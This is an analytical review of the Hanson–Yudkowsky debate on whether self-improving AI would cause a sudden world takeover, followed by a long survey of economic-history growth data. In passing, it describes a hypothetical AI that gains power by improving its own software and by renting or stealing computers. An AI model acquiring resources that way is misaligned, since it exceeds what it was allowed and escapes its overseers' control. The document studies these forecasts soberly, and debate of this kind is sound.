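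The comparison with Moore's law is only partly fair to Hanson. Moore's law describes steady growth under one set of causes, so it should fail when those causes change. Hanson's series already includes such changes, because the causes of growth changed at every jump between growth modes. He did not expect the economy to keep doubling every 15 years after machines replaced human labour. Yudkowsky's objection still applies to the size of the next jump, because a new kind of cause could produce a jump unlike the earlier ones.

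### One or two bits of surprise

At the end of the post, Yudkowsky asked how surprised Hanson would be if his series of exponentials did not continue, because the next one was too fast, too slow or not an exponential. In a comment that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Hanson answered with his estimate of a quarter to a half and added that he would feel only "one or two bits of surprise". An event with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits of surprise, so one bit is as surprising as a fair coin landing heads, and two bits are as surprising as two heads in a row.

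Hanson had forecast a doubling time of a week to a month, but he conceded up to a 50% chance that history would not continue in roughly that way.

This is a much smaller concession about a takeover, because the series would also fail if growth never sped up again or sped up only slightly, and one AI would not control the world in either case.

In the same comment, he said it was about time Yudkowsky revealed the analysis behind his expectation that a single machine would suddenly become able to take over the world. The next day Yudkowsky posted an essay about the origin of life.

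### The first replicator

In "The First World Takeover", Yudkowsky wrote that for nine billion years after the Big Bang nothing in the universe built on earlier successes. A star that burned longer than others did not pass on its structure to new stars. Then a molecule, perhaps a short strand of RNA in a tidal pool, began to copy itself. Some copies had errors, a few of which made better replicators, and these produced variants of their own.

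He used invented numbers to explain why the copying errors mattered more than the number of copies. If the replicator had a 10⁻³⁰ probability of forming and then made ten billion copies of itself, someone looking at things at random would be 10¹⁰ times as likely to find the pattern, but the probability would still be only 10⁻²⁰. Any mountain on the early Earth probably weighed far more than all the copies together. The errors mattered more because they produced new designs close to the original.

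Yudkowsky also imagined replacing several tons of primitive life on the early Earth with a few dozen modern cells. The total mass of life would fall and soon recover, so a curve of the kind Hanson fitted would at first show a setback, even though evolution had jumped ahead by billions of years.

Yudkowsky called the origin of life a takeover because everything alive today descends from the first replicator. He wrote that no extrapolation from the previous nine billion years would have predicted it, and that the replicator could not share or trade improvements because there was nothing else to trade with.

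Hanson replied that he could not imagine Yudkowsky thought they disagreed about anything important in this history. His one correction was that life had more likely than not started before Earth existed. Yudkowsky said he had expected them to disagree about interpretation or emphasis, but Hanson jokingly declined to argue about either.

Common descent, however, is weak evidence of a first-mover advantage. If an island has a fixed number of families and chance alone decides how many sons each has, everyone will eventually have the same surname, even though no family had an advantage. Similarly, if early Earth had several kinds of replicator, the ancestor of modern life could have been a late arrival that survived by luck.

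Yudkowsky thought the first replicator probably had no rivals, because if replicators formed easily, the stars should already be full of life. If so, it won without a contest, but a new AI project would start in a world full of people, firms and probably other AI projects, all looking for better designs and able to copy or obstruct it.

The first replicator won, but its descendants split into millions of species that eat and compete with one another. Yudkowsky granted that evolution had taken over the world and that few copies of the original pattern remain. In a comment of 16 November, he had listed this kind of splitting among the factors that affect a winner's dominance, since successful competitors that divide and differentiate are more likely to form a family of lineages. His argument about AI goals requires a winner that keeps its goals as it grows, but the first replicator had no goals.

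### Human brains and the chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's other case was the human brain. In a comment on Hanson's post about Engelbart's team, he had asked how Engelbart differed from the "two previous occasions" when something had taken over the world, and added that he did not mean farming or industry. Hanson replied by pointing to his June post on why first-mover advantages shrink.

On 23 November Yudkowsky posted "Surprised by Brains", an imaginary conversation between two observers who have watched the whole history of the universe but never met an intelligent being. The Believer expects human brains to design things about a thousand times as fast as natural selection. The Skeptic objects that animal brains have existed for hundreds of millions of years without doing anything of the kind. The Believer's boldest forecast is that in a billion years, brains will be able to design a thousand-part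 machine in as little as a decade. The joke is that this forecast is far too cautious, since human engineers did much better within a few million years.

Yudkowsky wrote both sides of the dialogue already knowing the outcome. Someone predicting a change that never happened could have spoken just as boldly, and people forget such predictions. The dialogue is a good reminder that forecasts that sound absurd can be too cautious, but it doesn't show how to tell beforehand which ones are right.

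One exchange bears directly on Hanson's argument that trading partners are hard to displace. The Skeptic asks why chimpanzees would not share in the humans' success, and cites the law of comparative advantage, which implies that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is worse at everything. The Believer answers that explaining an idea to a chimpanzee will take more effort than the chimpanzee can ever give back. Both sides benefit only if the gains from trade exceed the effort of trading, so the Believer's answer identifies a gap in Hanson's argument if an AI is as far above people as people are above chimpanzees. It is less relevant to two AI projects that use similar methods and are a few months apart.

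### How the list of cases changes the forecast

Yudkowsky describes the first replicator and human brains as takeovers by one lineage, while Hanson describes farming and industry as changes that were not. If both descriptions are right, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for small samples, gives a rough forecast. After *k* takeovers in *n* cases, the probability that the next case is a takeover is (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

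| Cases counted as similar to AI | Takeovers | Probability for the next case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First replicator, human brains | 2 of 2 | 75% |
| First replicator, human brains, farming, industry | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| Human brains, farming, industry | 1 of 3 | 40% |
| Farming, industry | 0 of 2 | 25% |

The answer varies threefold with the choice of list, and no list gives a figure close to Hanson's, which was less than 1% for a sudden takeover by a hand-coded AI. His figure was for a much narrower event, since a species is not a single project and neither of the two takeovers was sudden by human standards. But even if none of the four cases counted as a takeover, the rule would still give 1 in 6. With so few cases, the result depends mostly on the formula's starting assumption of even odds, so a forecast below 1% has to come from beliefs about causes.

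Hanson could also accept the first replicator as evidence for his view. He had already written that early life seemed to have wiped out every rival, and that later winners had been less dominant. Adding life to the start of his list extends the trend towards smaller advantages. Yudkowsky thought the two takeovers happened because a new kind of optimization process appeared, while farming and industry were changes within an existing one.

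Both readings fit the four events because the two changes of optimization process were also the two earliest cases. Nobody can tell from these events alone whether the winner's advantage depends on how late a change comes or on what kind of change it is. Self-improving AI would come late and, if Yudkowsky is right, would also be a new kind of optimization process, so the two readings lead to opposite forecasts for it.

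Hanson's growth forecast leaves out the first replicator, the event that Yudkowsky considered closest to self-improving AI in importance. Hanson forecast from the ratio of each new growth rate to the old one. Before life the old rate was zero, so the ratio is infinite and he cannot use it in his calculation.

### Hammers, hemlock and the word "singularity"

Later on 19 November, Hanson objected to Yudkowsky's contrast between "surface" analogies and deeper causal reasoning. In "Abstraction, Not Analogy" he argued that everyone reasons with abstractions, which ignore some details to emphasise others, and that the right abstraction depends on the purpose. A person needs a hammer's length, head mass and recoil to estimate how much energy it delivers, but its colour and texture to judge it as a wall decoration. Comparing a hammer to a mask by colour is therefore superficial for someone packing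 a tool kit but central for someone decorating a wall.

Hanson claimed that the right abstractions for understanding the creation of machine minds came from research on innovation and economic growth, and that in those terms the arrival of humans, farming and industry were similar to it in relevant ways. Yudkowsky answered that nobody could have predicted the dawn of life by comparing it as a whole to any earlier event, but that an observer could have reasoned from familiar parts, such as atoms, to what they would do in a new arrangement. He would compare self-improving AI only to the dawn of life, and only to indicate how large an event it would be. Hanson felt that this ignored his point and asked whether he had completely failed to communicate.

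The next day, Yudkowsky (2008) asked in *Whence Your Abstractions?* where Hanson had got his categories. Hanson used "singularity" for the arrival of human brains, farming, industry and machine intelligence. Yudkowsky thought that to use one word for all of these was "very nearly to finish your thesis right there". The book version of his post uses the milder word "transition" in some places, which makes the complaint a little harder to follow.

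Yudkowsky used the death of Socrates to illustrate the difference between predicting from similarity and predicting from causes. One person predicts that hemlock will kill Socrates because it has killed other people. Another has never seen anyone drink hemlock, but knows enough chemistry to predict that a substance in it will stop his nerves from controlling his muscles. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post found the comparison unfair because it set what a five-year-old might say against what a college graduate might say. The commenter thought the real problem was how much each debater believed he knew about the mechanics involved. This criticism is good because the chemist's prediction is trustworthy only insofar as chemists have tested their theories on many other substances, and nobody had tested a theory of self-improving AI on anything similar.

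Yudkowsky's better example was about a tool kit. Hanson had written that how hard a tool is to carry depends on its volume and mass. Yudkowsky pointed out that a thin pin ten feet long has little of either but would still be a great nuisance to pack. Anyone who pictures packing it can see that shape matters too. So people use their understanding of causes to choose and correct their abstractions, even when they then take an outside view.

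Hanson replied that his categories came from the literature on economic growth and were "not just some arbitrary list of prior events". Yudkowsky's scenario was a sudden speed-up in the growth of a largely self-contained system whose capacity depends mainly on knowledge. Economists had spent decades studying such systems, and thousands of researchers had tested the concepts.

Calling AI the next transition after farming and industry assumes more about who gains than about growth, since Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected growth to speed up. The grouping makes it seem natural that the gains will spread as they did in those transitions, but a similar change in the growth rate is no evidence that they will.

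Hanson also relied on fewer tested concepts than he suggested. Economists had tested ideas such as returns to investment and the spread of knowledge between firms, but not the claim that world history is a series of growth modes, which Hanson himself had been the first to model formally, or the claim that first-mover advantage shrinks with each transition. Another commenter noted that Yudkowsky's own category, "optimization process", was no narrower, because it covers both natural selection and a human engineer.

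### The Lucas critique

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) restated his objection in terms from Hanson's own field, economics. He compared extrapolating growth curves to a famous mistake about inflation. Economists had observed that unemployment tended to be lower when inflation was higher, a relation called the Phillips curve. They observed it while the US central bank was trying to keep inflation moderate. When the bank let inflation rise to push unemployment down further, employers and workers came to expect the inflation, and the curve shifted. The United States ended up with both high inflation and high unemployment.

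The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a statistical regularity can fail when the behaviour behind it changes, so anyone predicting the effects of a new policy should model the people who produce the regularity. Economists call such a model the microfoundations. Yudkowsky argued that the growth record needed microfoundations too, because people with roughly constant brains had produced all the technological progress in it.

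Yudkowsky worked through what this could mean for Moore's law. Suppose computers double in speed every 18 months while people design them, and the researchers then begin to run on the computers. The first doubling takes 18 months, and each later one takes half as long as the last because the researchers have sped up too. Growth is then hyperbolic, and computer speed reaches infinity after 36 months. If the researchers benefit from every improvement immediately, instead of waiting for each doubling to finish, speed reaches infinity after 18 / ln 2, or about 26 months. Yudkowsky did not believe in the infinity or the exact shape of the curve, but he thought the calculation was an important hint that research would go much faster.

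Yudkowsky's argument of June 2008 had assumed constant research effort. He handles this better in the 2013 paper by noting that Intel had put exponentially more researcher-hours and money into each generation of chips. Computing power had still doubled faster than the investment. Suppose computing power doubles twice each time research effort doubles once. If the researchers run on the chips, one doubling of computing power also doubles the research effort, which produces two more doublings of computing power, and the process accelerates. So for this one industry, Yudkowsky's expectation still holds after accounting for the growth in research effort.

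The calculation leaves out the time that faster thinking can't save. If half of the 18 months goes on building factories and waiting for experiments, even infinitely fast researchers would only cut the doubling time to 9 months, until someone found a way to speed up the factories too. Yudkowsky mentions the need for faster tools and sensors, and in his scenario the AI at first avoids relying on new chip factories by improving its software and renting or stealing computers.

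Lucas's argument gives a reason to distrust an old curve, but it doesn't show whether later growth will be above or below it. Yudkowsky concluded that Hanson's estimates would be too low, because Hanson's earlier economic model of brain emulations had considered only the effect of having more workers. Yudkowsky expected larger or faster brains to help more than extra brains, and better-designed brains to help most, since no number of chimpanzees can do a human's intellectual work. Hanson, replying to a draft, said that leaving factors out of a formal model did not mean he thought they were negligible, and that models usually have to leave out something important.

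The paper best illustrates why causes matter with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which the physicist Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in December 1942. Each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split further atoms. If each neutron leads on average to more than one new neutron, the reaction grows. In Fermi's pile this average was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled about every two minutes until he shut the pile down after 28 minutes. The growth was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons arrived late. Had the other, prompt neutrons reached 1.0006 on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Someone who piled up uranium and watched only the neutron graph would have had no warning that growth could speed up so much.

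Fermi could calculate the danger because he understood neutrons and uranium. Yudkowsky admitted that nobody had a comparable understanding of how hard it is to improve a thinking machine, and he said he was not arguing by analogy. The example supports looking for the causes behind a curve, but it also shows how much a forecaster has to know about those causes before replacing the curve with a causal model.

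### Competing reference classes

Yudkowsky also complained that different people took different outside views of the same event. Kurzweil's reference class was technologies that follow Moore's law, and Hanson's was farming and industry. An online commenter had chosen "beliefs in coming of a new world", with a success rate of 0%. Yudkowsky called this "reference class tennis". He wrote that he had some idea of how to check against evidence when people proposed different causes, but he didn't know what to do when two people had each picked a reference class and expected everyone to accept the result.

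He suggested that an outside view should work less well when the new case differs from the old cases more than the old cases differ from one another. This year's Christmas shopping passes that test easily because it is much like the shopping of earlier years. Hanson's series is harder to judge, because the arrivals of humans, farming and industry already differ enormously from one another. Hanson could say that a regularity found across such different events is robust. Yudkowsky could say that people did the inventing in both farming and industry, whereas AI would do the inventing itself.

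Even a single field can provide several curves. In computer chess, exponentially more computing power had brought only steady gains in playing strength, while better programs had brought much larger gains. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, had a rating of about 2,700. By Yudkowsky's figures, a later program called Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 with about a fifth of the computing power. People can therefore cite the hardware or the software, depending on whether they want to expect slow or fast progress in AI. Yudkowsky argued that a good model should explain both facts instead of treating one as typical.

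His last complaint was that Hanson's forecast was too precise. He didn't think anyone should be able to say that the next growth mode would have a doubling time between a month and a year. He conceded that "I don't know, so you can't know either" is a suspicious argument, and that complicated causal models are hard to fit to limited data. Hanson's two ways of fitting the record gave a wide spread of results, which is a better reason to think the forecast was too precise.

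### Hanson's defence

Hanson answered the charge of reference class tennis in *Foom Debate, Again* (2013). Yudkowsky had written the previous June that farming and industry were Hanson's "one true analogy". Hanson denied this and said he was not claiming that a hidden law made such events have the same causes or appear at particular times. He thought the transitions to humans, farming and industry gave a "useful if weak" starting estimate of what causes such events, how often they happen and how unequally they spread the gains. He wrote that these transitions were very rare, that the gains had spread more equally each time, and that better ways to share innovations seemed to have been the main cause.

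This position is more careful than the one Yudkowsky attacked, and it partly avoids the Lucas critique. If better sharing caused the earlier transitions and also spread their benefits, Hanson has a causal reason to expect the same of the next one. But this holds only if the next transition also comes from better sharing. In his 2008 article for IEEE Spectrum, he had expected it to come from machines that replace human labour, and their owner may not want to share anything.

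Hanson granted that AIs' ability to redesign their own minds would be a new factor and might help them improve. But he argued that many dozens of factors had come and gone over the last few million years, while overall growth had suddenly and lastingly sped up only three times. He therefore thought one more factor was unlikely to produce a foom, unless the concepts of growth economics gave some reason to think it special. If "many dozens" means sixty, the rate is three in sixty, or 5%.

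That figure is the chance that an ordinary new factor speeds up the whole economy, and Hanson had already named machine intelligence as the most likely cause of the next speed-up. His argument is therefore a reason to doubt that self-redesign will add a further jump beyond the one from replacing human labour. It can't show that AI will leave growth unchanged, and he didn't intend it to. Yudkowsky would answer that self-redesign is not an ordinary factor, because it changes the process that produces all the others.

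In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson wanted the established concepts of growth economics to guide thinking about AI only "until we actually see substantial AI self-growth". He accepted that a mature study of such growth could change how people think about growth in general.

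## The data re-examined, 2014 to 2026: separate modes or continuous acceleration?

Hanson's argument depends on the growth record containing a few sudden jumps. Other researchers studied much the same figures and saw no clear jumps. In their view, the world economy has been accelerating for thousands of years, because a larger population finds more ideas and better ideas support a larger population. If so, farming and industry were parts of a single curve, and Hanson has no past transitions from which to forecast the next one.

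### A larger population finds more ideas

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published the most famous curve of this kind, a hyperbola fitted to 24 estimates of world population across two thousand years. It reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. That date has now passed, and the world population is just over eight billion. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist quoted in Gibbs's *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (2026), says that the exact day was a joke and that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The calculation gave the date only to within five and a half years either way.

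Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing von Foerster's paper with him. Von Foerster wanted people to curb population growth before the planet's limits did, and did not expect the population to explode. On Rocha's account, his larger point was that curves fitted to the past fail when the system they describe can adapt.

In the simplest hyperbola, each doubling takes half the time left before the curve reaches infinity. Population was doubling about every 30 years in 1960. The formula implied a doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025, as Shendruk (2026) explains in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*. That forecast is wrong even with a margin of five and a half years. But the formula stayed fairly close to the true figures until about 1993, and Cohen says it failed because people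 chose to have fewer children.

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer gave the curve an economic explanation. Unlike a field, the idea of a plough can be used by everyone at once. A larger population contains more people who might have a useful idea. For most of history, better techniques mainly led to population growth, and the larger population found the next ideas sooner.

Suppose output is *A* · *P*^α, where *A* is technology, *P* is population, and α is less than one because land is fixed. If output per person always returns to a subsistence level *m*, then *A* · *P*^α = *m* · *P*, so *P*^(1−α) = *A*/*m*, and every improvement in technology eventually increases the population. If each person raises technology by the same small percentage a year, technology and population both grow at rates proportional to *P*. If each person instead adds a fixed amount, that amount is a smaller percentage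 gain as technology advances, so both growth rates rise only as *P*^α, or *P*^(2/3) if α is two-thirds.

Both cases have the same form:

growth rate = *s* · *y*^*B*

Here *y* is the size of the population or economy and *s* is a constant. If *B* is zero, the growth rate never changes and growth is exponential. If *B* is above zero, growth accelerates continuously. Every doubling in size multiplies the growth rate by 2^*B*, and a curve now growing at rate *g* reaches infinity in 1/(*B* · *g*) years.

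AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* analyzes De Long's series without his adjustment for new goods and implies a *B* between 0.5 and 0.75. By its estimate, an economy growing at 1% a year would reach infinite size in about 200 years, which is what the formula gives for *B* = 0.5. Kremer's own estimate of *B* was higher, at 1.22, based on population figures covering a million years up to 1960, according to Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020).

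Hanson's growth modes give a similar *B*. In his CES table, world product doubled 8.9 times during foraging, and the growth rate then doubled 7.9 times. During farming, world product doubled 7.6 times before the growth rate doubled another 7.2 times. Dividing the doublings in the growth rate by the preceding doublings in world product gives a *B* of 0.89 for foraging and 0.95 for farming. So Hanson and Kremer roughly agree on how much the growth rate has risen for a given rise in size, but they disagree about whether it rose in steps or continuously.

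Roodman points out that separate modes would also lead to a singularity, where output becomes infinite, if they kept coming and each was much faster than the last. Hanson predicted only one more mode, partly because he expected the economy to reach physical limits soon afterwards.

### Eight adjustable numbers against three

Hanson's two models of separate growth modes have eight adjustable numbers each, while a hyperbola has three (its scale, *B* and the date of infinity), or two if *B* is fixed at one. His models' lower average errors, 1.7% and 1.8% against 10% for the best hyperbola, are therefore weaker evidence for separate modes than they seem.

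Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, raised the problem in the discussion under Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), a review of the evidence for continuous acceleration. He argued that a model with twice as many parameters should fit the data much better even if it is wrong. Someone who finds "three exponentials" as plausible as "one accelerating curve" must still divide that belief among many possible sets of dates and growth rates, so each set starts out less likely.

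The Bayesian information criterion is one standard way to penalize a model for extra parameters. With *n* data points, it adds ln *n* to the model's score for each parameter and subtracts *n* times the logarithm of the factor by which the model reduces squared error, so a lower score is better. For Hanson's 54 points, five extra parameters add 5 · ln 54, or about 20, while reducing the error from 10% to 1.8% subtracts 54 · ln((10/1.8)²), or about 185.

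That overstates the advantage, because the formula treats the 54 errors as independent. Hanson's main misses were swings lasting 500 to 1,500 years, during which the errors at neighbouring points all have the same sign. But even with only ten independent points, the gain in fit would be about 34 and the penalty for the extra parameters about 12, so those parameters don't account for Hanson's better fit.

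The better fit is evidence against a simple hyperbola but not necessarily evidence for steps, because Hanson did not compare his models with a smooth curve that also had eight adjustable parameters. Christiano noted that three plain exponentials fit the data after 1500 terribly. Hanson's models avoid this problem by making the transition to industry gradual. In the CES combination, the transition takes more than four centuries, and the growth rate rises throughout. So for the centuries with the best data, Hanson's preferred model also describes continuous acceleration. The two readings differ mainly about earlier periods, where the data are much worse.

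### Roodman's model with random shocks

A curve fixed in time has another weakness. If a plague sets the economy back by a century, every later point lies below the curve, even if growth then follows the equation perfectly. David Roodman, who worked for the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, built a model in 2020 that restarts from wherever the economy happens to be. In simplified form:

growth rate = *s* · *y*^*B* + δ + a random shock

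The constant δ stands for steady losses, such as wear and forgotten knowledge. The model has four adjustable numbers, including the typical size of the shocks. Roodman chose the values that made each observation as likely as possible given the one before it.

He then used the model to generate alternative histories. In his essay for Open Philanthropy, he shows twenty that start from the world economy of 10,000 BC. One takes off by 3000 BC, while some still haven't taken off by AD 5000. He imagines that in the early case someone invented the wheel a thousand years sooner and other inventions followed.

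Roodman estimated *B* on several versions of the data:

| Data | *B* | Median year of infinite output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From 1,000,000 BC, yearly figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| From 1,000,000 BC, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From 10,000 BC, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.55 | 2047 |
| The same, but ending in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| The same, ending in 2000, with De Long's figures | 0.52 | 2022 |

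He slightly preferred the third row, where *B* is 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, every doubling of the economy raises the growth rate by 46%, so each doubling takes about two-thirds as long as the last. The lowest estimate, 0.43, came from a version that starts in 10,000 BC and uses yearly figures after 1950. All six estimates are well above zero and well below Kremer's figure.

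Roodman did not believe output would become infinite. He thought the infinity meant the model leaves out something that starts to matter when growth is fast, such as the time people take to adopt an invention, or limited natural resources. When he added resources that growth uses up to the model, the simulated economy shot upwards and then collapsed. He concluded that the world economy is less stable than standard growth theory suggests, and that it might explode or implode.

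Roodman's theoretical argument is a problem for Hanson's long stretches of steady growth. In the standard models, people, capital and technology produce output, some of which goes into making more of them. If all three depend on output, steady growth almost never happens. Economists usually get steady growth by assuming that technology or population grows at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model. But output per person in the United States has grown at a fairly steady 1.7% a year since 1820, which Roodman admits his theory does not easily explain.

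The model underpredicts growth during the industrial revolution. Roodman fitted it only to data up to 1700 and simulated growth to 1820. Actual world product in 1820 was higher than in 95% of the simulations. He did the same for 1870 and 1913, each time including the data up to the previous date, and both times the actual figure was above the 90th percentile of the simulations. If the model were right, three such results in a row would have a probability of about one in a thousand. Roodman wrote that the results strongly suggest that growth in the nineteenth century broke with the past.

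This is some of the best evidence for Hanson's view, and it comes from the leading model of the opposing view. But the break is modest. Roodman's graph of world product against the time left until 2047 is close to a straight line, and the industrial revolution is only a small deviation from it.

Income per person is harder to reconcile with a smooth curve. When Roodman fitted the equation to world output per person, *B* was 1.70, and the typical simulated history exploded by 6600 BC. Income stayed nearly flat for thousands of years and then rose very fast, and the equation can't reproduce both. Roodman considered total output the better measure of the capacity to innovate, and thought the equation less suited to income per person because it mixes several causes. But most growth in total output before 1800 was population growth, so total output can follow a smooth curve even if the way people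 produced things changed abruptly.

Roodman's preferred data can't be used to test the transition from foraging to farming. They begin in 10,000 BC, and the next figure is for 5000 BC, so they contain no earlier period of foraging to compare with farming.

### Garfinkel's review and the replies

Roodman mostly compared accelerating growth with a constant growth rate throughout history, a view almost nobody defends. Ben Garfinkel compared accelerating growth with a single large change around the industrial revolution. He pointed out that a positive *B* for the whole of history can't be used to distinguish between the two. If growth had been zero until 1700 and a steady 2% a year after that, a regression would still give a positive *B*, because growth was faster when the economy was bigger.

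So Garfinkel looked at the period before the industrial revolution, when the two views make different predictions. Using population data like Kremer's from 10,000 BC to 1700, he found a range for *B* of roughly −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero, the value that would mean no acceleration. *B* did not become clearly positive until he included data up to about 1750. When he gave longer intervals more weight, *B* was clearly positive for most of the period, but mainly because of the interval from 10,000 to 5000 BC. Without that interval, he again found no clear acceleration until about the industrial revolution.

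The range rules out Kremer's value but only just excludes Roodman's 0.55. Roodman objected that Garfinkel's paper spent too much effort rejecting a *B* of exactly one, when any value above zero is enough for growth to accelerate continuously and eventually become infinite. Garfinkel agreed that whether *B* is above zero was the more important question.

Roodman also objected that Garfinkel had not said what kind of errors to expect. If the errors can be anything, any curve fits any data, so a fair test needs a rule for how shocks arise and carry over from one period to the next. Garfinkel accepted this too, but thought the early data were so poor that he would not put much weight on a result that depended on the choice of rule.

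Garfinkel also favoured a break for reasons drawn from economic history. Britain produced a very large share of the key inventions of the industrial revolution. China was similarly advanced and had roughly 30 times as many people, yet historians usually find little technological progress there in the same period, which is surprising if population drives invention. Countries also grow at different rates for reasons unrelated to population size. South Korea's economy may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of its history. Bad institutions can hold growth back, and removing them can start a surge.

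Garfinkel also thought the energy supply limited farming economies. Nearly all their energy came from plants, which were eaten by people and animals or burned as fuel, so they had little room to increase the energy each worker used. Industry raised that limit by using fossil fuels, although he conceded that coal mattered little before the nineteenth century and can't explain the faster growth between 1500 and 1800.

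Christiano replied that a long list of causes is a poor argument for a jump, because schools, fuels, markets and science would all have had to change at about the same time. If each had changed at its own random date, growth would have sped up gradually. He also thought Britain's lead over China could be chance. Random shocks in a model like Roodman's can shift the timing of a takeoff by about 500 years, so China might have industrialised a few centuries later. Garfinkel thought the evidence was against this. China's population more than doubled in the eighteenth century, but he attributed the growth largely to crops from the Americas and newly cultivated land, and saw little sign of faster innovation.

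The case of China weakens the population theory more than it supports Hanson's exponentials. Garfinkel doubted that growth in earlier eras was steady. The alternative he found most likely was that growth before industry was irregular, with a rough upper limit on its speed in each era. On that view, the possible speed of growth changed greatly, but there were no constant growth rates whose ratios could be used to forecast the next rate.

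The economic historian Anton Howes explains in a comment how a long acceleration could stay hidden in total output. A huge improvement in manufacturing in 1300 would hardly have affected the total, because most people worked in farming. By the time manufacturing was large enough for its growth to show, it might have been improving for centuries. This fits Hanson's picture of a small, fast-growing sector that eventually determines the growth rate of the whole economy. It also means that total output can jump long after the change that caused it.

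Roodman allowed that growth might not follow a smooth curve, writing that accelerations "may be best seen as episodic". He said his favourite part of Garfinkel's review was the archaeological evidence that farming had brought distinct accelerations in different regions.

### How much the ancient figures can bear

Early figures for world output combine an estimate of population with an estimate of income per person, and both are weak. Roodman takes these margins of error for population from a database built for climate research:

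| Year | Margin of error |
| --- | --- |
| 2000 | ±1% |
| 1900 | ±5% |
| 1700 | ±25% |
| AD 1 | ±75% |
| 10,000 BC | ±100% |

Published estimates rarely differ by more than 30%, but this agreement is misleading because authors have often copied or adjusted one another's figures. Ten sources may contain only as much information as one or two. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC came from a single speculative paragraph in a much older book.

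Christiano showed that the evidence for acceleration before industry depends heavily on the population estimate for AD 1. Suppose the population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700. At that rate, it would have grown about 13,000-fold over the previous 10,000 years. The true increase was far smaller, so growth must have sped up before industry. But the estimate for AD 1 could easily be off by 50%, in which case growth up to 1500 might have been only twofold. At that rate, the population would have grown a hundredfold over the previous 10,000 years, which is quite believable without any acceleration.

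Christiano accepted that this removes one of the main data points for acceleration between the farming and industrial revolutions, but he did not think it favours Hanson. He thought that without that point, people should fall back on what they had found plausible beforehand, and he found one noisy, accelerating process more plausible than two sudden jumps.

Roodman checked whether errors in the ancient figures would change his result. Lowering all of them by his margin of error gave a *B* of 0.49, and raising all of them gave 0.62. This is reassuring about a bias that shifts every early estimate in the same direction, but less so about growth rates between neighbouring dates, which are distorted most by errors that differ from one date to the next.

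The evidence for foragers is even thinner. Kremer and Roodman used three estimates that the ecologist Edward Deevey published in 1960: 125,000 people in one million BC, one million in 300,000 BC and 3.34 million in 25,000 BC. Adding the usual estimate of 4 million for 10,000 BC gives successive doubling times of about 233,000, 158,000 and 58,000 years. Foragers' growth seems to accelerate, as Kremer's theory predicts. But if the figure for 25,000 BC were 14% higher, the last doubling time would be about 200,000 years, and most of the acceleration would disappear.

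Hanson replaced Deevey's estimates with two newer ones, and Roodman found problems with both. The estimate for the earlier date comes from genetic evidence and covers only the breeding population from which people today descend. Many other humans may have been alive at the time without leaving descendants. The estimate for the later date, half a million people, comes from Kenneth Weiss, who multiplied an assumed density of 0.28 people per square kilometre by an assumed area of 34.5 million square kilometres. The product is actually about 9.7 million people, about 19 times the published figure. When Roodman contacted him, Weiss readily assumed there was a mistake.

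These were Hanson's only two data points before 10,000 BC. With the corrected product, the population would have been more than twice as large in 750,000 BC as in 10,000 BC, so foragers' numbers would have fallen instead of doubling every 230,000 years. The error is probably in the density, since Deevey assumed a density more than 20 times lower for a later date. But the forager growth rate still depends on such assumptions rather than on measurement. Hanson's speed-up from foraging to farming, a factor of about 245, is calculated from that rate and is one of only three numbers behind his forecast.

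There are other reasons to doubt that the forager growth rate was steady. Garfinkel thought that human evolution and changes in climate probably explain most of the variation in population during that period. Roodman preferred to leave out the time before language emerged, which he put at 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, because people could not share ideas in the same way until then.

Income per person adds further uncertainty. De Long's relation between income and population growth comes from a period when people were escaping from subsistence, so it may not hold for people who remained at subsistence. His method gives a rise in income from $404 to $494 between AD 1 and 1000, while Angus Maddison's later estimates show a slight fall, from $467 to $453.

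Roodman's own method has a similar flaw. Where he had no estimates, he assumed that income rose and fell with population. As a result, world income per person falls slightly between 1300 and 1400 in his series, although historians think the survivors of the Black Death in Europe became richer.

Archaeology offers a more independent check. Radiocarbon dating gives the age of charcoal, bones and other remains. If larger populations leave more remains, the number of dated finds from each period gives a rough population curve. The curve has to be corrected because older material has had more time to decay. Garfinkel looked at published curves for several regions. Most show a large burst of growth within a few thousand years, which archaeologists often link to the start of intensive farming. In many regions, the population then levelled off or fell. Growth during the millennia that contain these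 bursts was about as fast as usual estimates put it for AD 1 to 1500.

If these curves are right, they partly support Hanson. Farming brought a large acceleration in each region, and growth did not keep speeding up afterwards. But the curves show a burst followed by a plateau, whereas Hanson's modes are steady exponentials. The bursts also came at different times in different places, so the world total would change much more smoothly than any one region did.

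Christiano was not convinced by the curves, because random shocks to an accelerating process also produce bursts, and a researcher can always find some event near the start of each one. He suspected that archaeologists sometimes date "intensive" farming by the growth it is supposed to explain. People who settle down also leave different remains, so the number of finds may rise faster than the population. Garfinkel estimated a roughly one-in-three chance that radiocarbon data are nearly useless for this dispute.

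Genetic data turned out to be less useful. Geneticists estimate the effective population, a measure of genetic diversity that can fall while the number of people rises. This can happen if a tribe with better farming wipes out its neighbours and multiplies. Garfinkel had hoped to use these estimates as a rough guide to growth, but he agreed that they probably can't be used that way.

### The slowdown since 1960

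The recent data are excellent, and they count against continuous acceleration. Roodman's essay for Open Philanthropy notes that world population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. Output growth has held up better, partly because China and other poor countries have been catching up, but it has stopped accelerating. AI Impacts found that the acceleration slowed during the twentieth century and had reversed over the last 50 years of its data. In Roodman's tests, world product has been lower than his model predicted at every date since 1960.

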